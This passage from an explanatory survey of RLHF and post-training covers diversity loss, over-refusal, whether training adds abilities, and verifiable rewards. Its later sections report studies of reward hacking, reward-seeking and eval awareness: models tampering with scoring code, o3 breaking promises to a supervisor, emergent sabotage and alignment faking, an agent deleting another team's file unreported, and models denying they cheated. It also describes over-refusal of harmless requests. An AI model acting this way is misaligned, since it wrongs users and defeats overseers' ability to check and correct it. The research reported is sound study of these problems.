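Their remedy is to ask the model for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. On the poem task, this kind of prompt kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with about a quarter for an ordinary request. People who rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) gave an average of 1.83 for ordinary requests and 3.01 for the new prompt. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026)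 likewise reports that the new prompt did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. Most of the benefit on such tasks seems to come from requesting several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

### How much variety remains?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

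| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning here mostly used automatic checks, so the table doesn't measure RLHF with a learned reward model. The table does show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. RL-Zero was much less reliable, though, solving 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much variety during fine-tuning because only two models had written its examples. Instruct's examples came from more sources, but its fine-tuning also started from the Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

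Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained. For stories, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet a model used as a judge rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. This benefits a person who wants one good story, but may not benefit someone who wants twenty different ideas.

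Different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended prompts and found that they often gave strikingly similar answers. It reported that when 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and there were also many rarer comparisons.

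Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but question how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common. By this measure, answers to the same prompt look alike even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the threshold for strong similarity, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. The effect is therefore real but smaller than the original comparison suggests.

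Nobody knows whether the models' answers are more alike than people's would be, and people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The similarity between different companies' models can't be attributed to RLHF alone, because the models may also share much of their pretraining text.

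### Over-refusal

Some models released in 2023 refused harmless requests because of a single word. Lambert describes how Llama 2's chat model declined to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and Claude 2.1 did the same for Python processes. "Refuse anything about killing" is a simple rule, like "longer is better", that fits many training examples but fails on others.

Lambert attributes these refusals mainly to developers' guidelines for the data and the balance they chose between safety and usefulness, rather than to RLHF itself. The models' standing instructions also contributed. Developers have since built tests for over-refusal and narrowed what they want models to refuse, and the problem has become less prominent.

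## Does this training add abilities or only bring out what the model already has?

RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives, which suggests that it mostly selects from what the base model could already write. If so, a base model that lacks an ability won't gain it from preference training, however good the comparisons are. Some researchers disagree and think preference training and reinforcement learning also teach new skills. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by "a new ability".

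### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that this training only brings out abilities the model already has. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

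Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples were popular posts from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

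These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The assistants also had different base models, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 doesn't show that RLHF is unnecessary. The experiment shows that a strong base model can learn to respond like an assistant from very little fine-tuning data. LIMA was less reliable on safety, which only 13 of its training examples covered. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

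Training on style alone does not bring out all of a model's abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task examples worked far better for school mathematics and multi-step questions. But 1,000 problems are very few to learn arithmetic from, so the model probably acquired most of that skill in pretraining too.

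Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable. They asked how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ on task } T \ge \delta\,\},$$

where P is a program that can use the model's parameters θ. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked.

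Without any help, the pretrained models tested solved between 3% and 30% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the best score obtained from the pretrained model required a program of about 600 kilobytes. After full post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference.

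This supports the hypothesis, but post-training also raised the highest score the models could reach. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, that score rose from 58% to 83%. Some of the increase may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were in the post-training data.

Human rankings also contain little information. Nine answers can be ranked in 9! ways, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, and InstructGPT's rankings for 33,000 prompts held at most 76 kilobytes. That is too little to teach a model many facts, but the GSM8K result shows that far less information can greatly change its behaviour.

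### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Multiple-choice questions mostly test what a model knows and don't require it to write a useful answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the RLHF model did much better than the base model.

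Post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. When a calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. The formula for the best policy may explain how calibration can get worse while exam scores stay the same. Suppose the base model gives one option 70% and another 30%, and the reward model scores the first 0.2 higher. Training with λ = 0.1 raises the first option's probability to about 95%. The model still picks the same option, so it is right just as often, but it is now overconfident.

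### What the mathematics rules out

The same formula seems to imply that this training only brings out what the model already has, because the best policy only reweights answers that the reference policy can already give.

But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so this rules out nothing. If λ = 0.1 and one answer gets a reward of 1 while all others get 0, training raises that answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Someone who tried the base model a hundred times would probably never have seen the answer, and would reasonably call it new.

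If the answer's starting probability is one in a trillion, training raises it only to about 2 in 100 million. Two more rounds of training, each with the latest policy as the reference, raise it to 91%, which is mathematically the same as training once with a third of the KL weight. But PPO can reinforce an answer only after sampling it, and it would almost certainly never sample this one.

Training in stages can get around this. Suppose the answer needs four unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Training on easier prompts that need only one of these steps could reinforce each step separately. If each step reached 50%, the complete answer would appear about once in 16 attempts. The formula leaves this out because it treats every prompt separately, whereas training a network on one prompt changes its answers to others.

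*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives good answers often enough.

### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI has published scores after each stage of training for two families of models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models the institute trained from scratch. Each cell below gives the scores after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that relied mostly on automatic checks. The two projects score the tests differently, so only changes within a row are comparable.

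| Model | MATH (competition mathematics) | HumanEval+ (programming) | IFEval (exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 |
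| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 90.0 → 91.6 → 91.4 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |

DPO often improved on supervised fine-tuning, but it made both Olmo models worse at following exact instructions and the largest Tülu model worse at mathematics. Its gains for Olmo were clearer on harder tests. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

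These gains go well beyond tone and format, but they don't show what a model can learn from human feedback, because other language models produced the preference data. For Tülu 3, a language model judged answers from the supervised fine-tuned model and from other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already written many of the mathematics and programming examples used for that fine-tuning.

Olmo 3 Think's preference data needed no judge at all. For each prompt, the larger Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. *Olmo 3* tested whether the gain came simply from copying the larger model, using an early 7-billion-parameter version:

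| Training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 70.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
| DPO, preferring Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 |

Imitating the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between those answers and the smaller model's made it better. Both sets of answers came from outside Olmo, and the difference between them may have taught it to avoid the smaller model's mistakes.

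The contrast can also teach unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the DPO stage more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophancy than training only on the Qwen pairs.

### Given enough attempts, the base model catches up

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

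$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average first-attempt score rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when given 128 attempts at each. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

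Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, the results were the same.

Fine-tuning on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. This supports the idea that new abilities come more easily from outside data than from rewarding a model's own attempts. *Olmo 3* likewise reports that DPO on the Qwen pairs improved pass@k on AIME.

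Even if reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, it still has much to bring out. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, and every trained model scored more than 40 points lower on its first attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including problems from a test outside the training data. A larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When training used only problems that the starting model had failed to solve, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

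Luck may explain some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Luck is a less likely explanation for the higher total after training on hard problems.

Others argue that most experiments stop training too soon. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work claiming that models find new solutions if they train for long enough on unfamiliar tasks. It concludes that the outcome depends on the base model, and that training mostly sharpens abilities where the model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

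The Allen Institute extended its 32-billion-parameter Olmo run from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, another test of following exact instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance was still improving when the institute ran out of computing resources. Short runs therefore understate the benefits, but average scores can't show whether the model solved problems that its base model could not solve.

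*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models and found that whether it added reasoning ability or only sharpened existing ability depended on the rest of the training process. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final output probabilities but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. This favours the view that training brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones, though only for arithmetic.

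### What would count as a new ability?

Even a network with random parameters gives every proof some tiny probability. If an ability counts as new only when the base model could never have produced the right answer, then that network can already prove theorems, and no training has ever added an ability.

Yue and colleagues use a more practical standard: a model already has an ability if it can find the answer in a realistic number of attempts. By this standard, most of the gains they measured came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. Training on a stronger model's answers does add abilities, and reinforcement learning appears to add some on problems at the edge of what the base model can do.

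For most users, an ability is something a model can do reliably on the first attempt. One correct answer among 256 is useful to a programmer whose tests can identify it, but not to a patient who can't tell which answer is correct. By this definition, reinforcement learning adds abilities, and so does RLHF wherever it makes good answers much more common.

On long tasks, greater reliability can produce an ability that is new even by the standard of Yue and colleagues. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time, even though training taught it no new steps.

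Knowledge is different, because practice can't supply a fact the model has never seen. Comparisons between a model's own answers can show which of its guesses people think is right, but each comparison provides at most one bit of information. The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore most convincing about knowledge. A developer whose model lacks the facts it needs will get more from further pretraining or a better-informed teacher than from more of these comparisons.

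## Do stronger models need a training signal other than human preference?

A comparison can teach a model only what the judge can notice, and judges miss more as code gets longer and questions get harder. Since 2025, developers have put much of their effort into tasks where a program can check the result. This needs no human judge and allows much longer training, but it works only where a check exists. A model can also exploit a flawed check, much as it exploits a flawed reward model.

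### Problems that better RLHF can't fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the method's problems by whether better RLHF could solve them. They call careless or unrepresentative labellers tractable, along with the loss of variety. The problems they call fundamental include these:

- People can't judge hard tasks well, and models can mislead them.
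- A single reward can't represent people who want different things.
- A reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct labels.
- Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking.
- A policy can misbehave after release even if every reward in training was right.

Developers have to use another method for these problems or add safeguards outside RLHF. Casper and colleagues didn't advise abandoning RLHF. The two groups of problems are also less distinct than their names suggest. Search engines and other tools made Skywork AI's labellers better judges, so developers can fix part of the first fundamental problem.

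Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a narrower argument in a 2024 post, where he called RLHF "just barely RL". DeepMind trained AlphaGo on whether it won its games. Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead. People would compare pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn which ones look better to them, and the policy would seek out positions that score well. He argued that the result would be a poor player, because positions that look good don't necessarily lead to wins, and the policy would soon find strange positions that the reward model overrates. Karpathy concluded that RLHF can run for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the policy starts to exploit the reward model. He thought RLHF still helps because picking the best of several poems is easier than writing one.

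Nathan Lambert defends preference training without denying this limit. His *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) still lists preference training as one of the three methods of post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. His position is compatible with Karpathy's, because Karpathy's argument is about how long a model can usefully train on a learned reward, while Lambert's is about what it takes to make a model useful to people.

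### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made verifiable rewards widely known. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, a program scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with a known one. In programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. Ai2 rewarded programs the same way when training Olmo 3, according to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*. A second reward, with the same weight, encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so the model could use any method to reach an answer.

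R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5 million answers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model in this training because it expected R1-Zero to exploit one over a long run.

A model can be trained for longer against a sound automated check than against a reward model, because the check's errors don't grow as the policy changes. If the correct answer is 42, a program that compares answers rejects 41, however unusual the reasoning behind it. This helps explain why many developers omit the KL penalty when training with such checks.

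DeepSeek did use preferences for the finished model. Lambert describes four stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more fine-tuning on the best of the model's own answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The final round added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training against them led to reward hacking. The 400 steps are at the low end of Karpathy's estimate. This is one developer's experience with one set of reward models, and better reward models would probably allow longer training.

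Many tasks have no such check. Karpathy's examples included summarising an article, telling a joke and answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. Even in mathematics, comparing final answers works for "find x" problems but not for proofs written in ordinary prose. Rubrics extend rewards to some open-ended tasks, but a language model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, so the reward again depends on a judge that can be wrong.

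### Where the computing power goes

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pretraining. Lambert compares the two for three models, in hours of use of a single processor (GPU-hours):

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (Reflection AI), October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
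| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Lambert estimated the pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small because Thinking Machines gave the length of the run but not the number of processors. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because it spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the processors less fully. Beam's run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

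The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates a similar change at the largest laboratories. In figures that Lambert reproduces, pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

None of these figures separates verifiable rewards from learned ones, so they don't show how much compute still goes into training on human preferences. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a training stage changes a model. InstructGPT's training used very little compute compared with GPT-3's, yet it turned a text predictor into something people could use.

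### What preference still decides

R1-Zero, which was trained on checks alone, produced reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages, because nothing in the reward discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered the model's scores.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that training on verifiable rewards allows a model's written reasoning to drift from ordinary language without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model was learning kinds of reasoning that its base model couldn't be made to produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, as DeepSeek found. The drift matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing.

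Human preferences still shape a model's tone most obviously, but they also shape its judgement. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable. No test can determine how much detail a worried patient wants, or when a model should ask a question before starting work. A program can check whether a model refuses the right requests only after developers have decided which ones it should refuse.

Models now make most of the individual preference judgements that people used to make. For example, DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. Human preferences then affect the reward model through the judging model's instructions and whatever the judging model had learned from people earlier.

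Some developers now train on the different rewards separately. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe, used for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among others, in which a developer first trains a specialist model for each domain. The developer then trains a single model to imitate the specialists on answers that the single model writes. A mathematics specialist can therefore train for a long time on checked answers without that run making the final model's conversational style worse.

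### Flawed checks

Automatic checks remove only one of the five fundamental problems listed above, because a program that compares answers doesn't need to generalise from human labels. They help with the first problem when the correct result is known. But a check can still be an imperfect reward. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' study also came from a model rewarded by an automatic check, which ran only the two easiest tests.

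The formula for the best policy shows when a flaw matters most. Suppose that a share p of the reference policy's answers are correct, that a share h are wrong but fool the check, and that both kinds earn a reward of 1. Training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, exp(1/λ), so under strong optimisation nearly every answer passes and the share that cheat approaches

$$\frac{h}{p+h}.$$

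If the policy starts by cheating 1% of the time, the result depends on how hard the problem is:

| Correct before training | Correct after training | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The model therefore ends up mostly cheating on problems it can rarely solve honestly, and stronger optimisation doesn't correct this. The share of correct answers still rises in every row, but only because the formula treats each problem separately. A real network that learns to cheat on hard problems may start cheating on easy ones too.

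*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes reasoning tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state the rule behind them. The check tested only whether the model's rule gave the right labels for those examples. Models trained on this reward stopped inferring rules and instead listed the examples with their labels, which passes the check but is useless for labelling new examples. A developer can fix this particular flaw by testing the rule on examples the model hasn't seen.

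A simple right-or-wrong reward also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Subtracting c points for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above c/(1+c), or 50% if c = 1. How large c should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which can't be determined by checking whether the answer is right.

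Models also take such shortcuts when they use tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. Models took them at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1-Zero, took shortcuts much less often on identical tasks. But V3 also had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which R1-Zero skipped, so R1-Zero's higher rate could be due to missing that training as much as to what it learned in its own.

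Training on rewards doesn't always teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and found it harder than expected to get models to exploit them through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests the choice of model was partly responsible. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated on other programming problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

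### Working for the grader

A model might also learn to think about what will be rewarded, a tendency called reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A simulated boat that circles forever collecting points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking. It might consider faking a test result but do the work properly because it decides the grader would notice, so it behaves well as long as it expects someone to check.

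This is hard to measure, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer another.
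2. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate of using the style minus the second's. If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Reading about a style can make a model use it more, regardless of who is said to like it. Both copies read about both styles, so subtracting one rate from the other should largely cancel this effect.

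The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. So the models became more responsive specifically to graders rather than to authority in general.

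They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
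|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after being told that the grader rewards finishing. Being told that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model is honest.

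The models tested were unfinished and came from a single run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The method did pass a reasonable test. After other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points, as expected if reward hacking and reward-seeking tend to go together.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, which found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 is a smaller model than o3 with a different mix of tasks, so the result doesn't refute the original. But it is now unsafe to assume that every model trained on checked answers becomes a reward-seeker.

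Olmo did change in a related way. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* counted how often the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, DPO lowered it sharply, and training with verifiable rewards raised it again. About three more weeks of that last stage roughly doubled it. A model has to notice a test before it can deliberately try to please whoever set it, though it can notice one without trying to please anyone.

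### Good manners in chat, sabotage at work

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested at Anthropic whether ordinary RLHF, applied afterwards, could remove bad habits learned from flawed checks. They told a model about ways to cheat, through documents or a prompt, and trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code.

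The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that looked like chat, but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed this. Training on one kind of prompt can leave behaviour on another kind almost unchanged, which is the same weakness seen with the KL penalty and InstructGPT's lost reading skills.

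Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in the RLHF training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With the third, the model kept cheating, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage, probably because the model no longer associated cheating with betrayal.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see. Every training task in the main runs could be cheated on, and they chose problems that were hard to solve honestly. This made the models learn to cheat faster, as the formula for flawed checks predicts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found part of the same pattern in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, so that part isn't unique to Anthropic's models.

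In 2026, OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in training makes a model behave better more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model also improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training.

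OpenAI didn't publish its scenarios, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They reproduced the main results with 100 steps of GRPO on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The traits carried over to new subjects, and the model was less affected by prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that those models had less room to improve and needed better training data than the study used. If so, the method may help less with the models that developers most want to improve.

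### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, news reports said that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat. The headline of 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, said that cheating on complex tasks had fallen below 5%. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

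| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4.7 and models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates above 10%. The table therefore shows a large difference between companies, but it doesn't show that rates have fallen over time.

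An earlier British test offers a little evidence about whether cheating has declined over time. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on five models that it had given computer security tasks. The cheating included looking up solutions online and attacking systems outside the task, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the models would not admit to it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each OpenAI model made 475 attempts, so the differences between the three could easily be chance, and they show no clear decline. The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a different test, so it can't be placed at the end of that series.

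The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, not only on how capable they are, and the spread in Gray Swan's table supports this. But even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carries out 1,000 such tasks a day would cheat about eight times.

A low rate may also mean either that the model has learned to do the work properly or that it has learned to recognise when someone is checking, as the late version of o3 did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still suspect that a scenario it has never seen is a test. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments like Højmark and colleagues', which change the model's beliefs about the grader while keeping the task the same.
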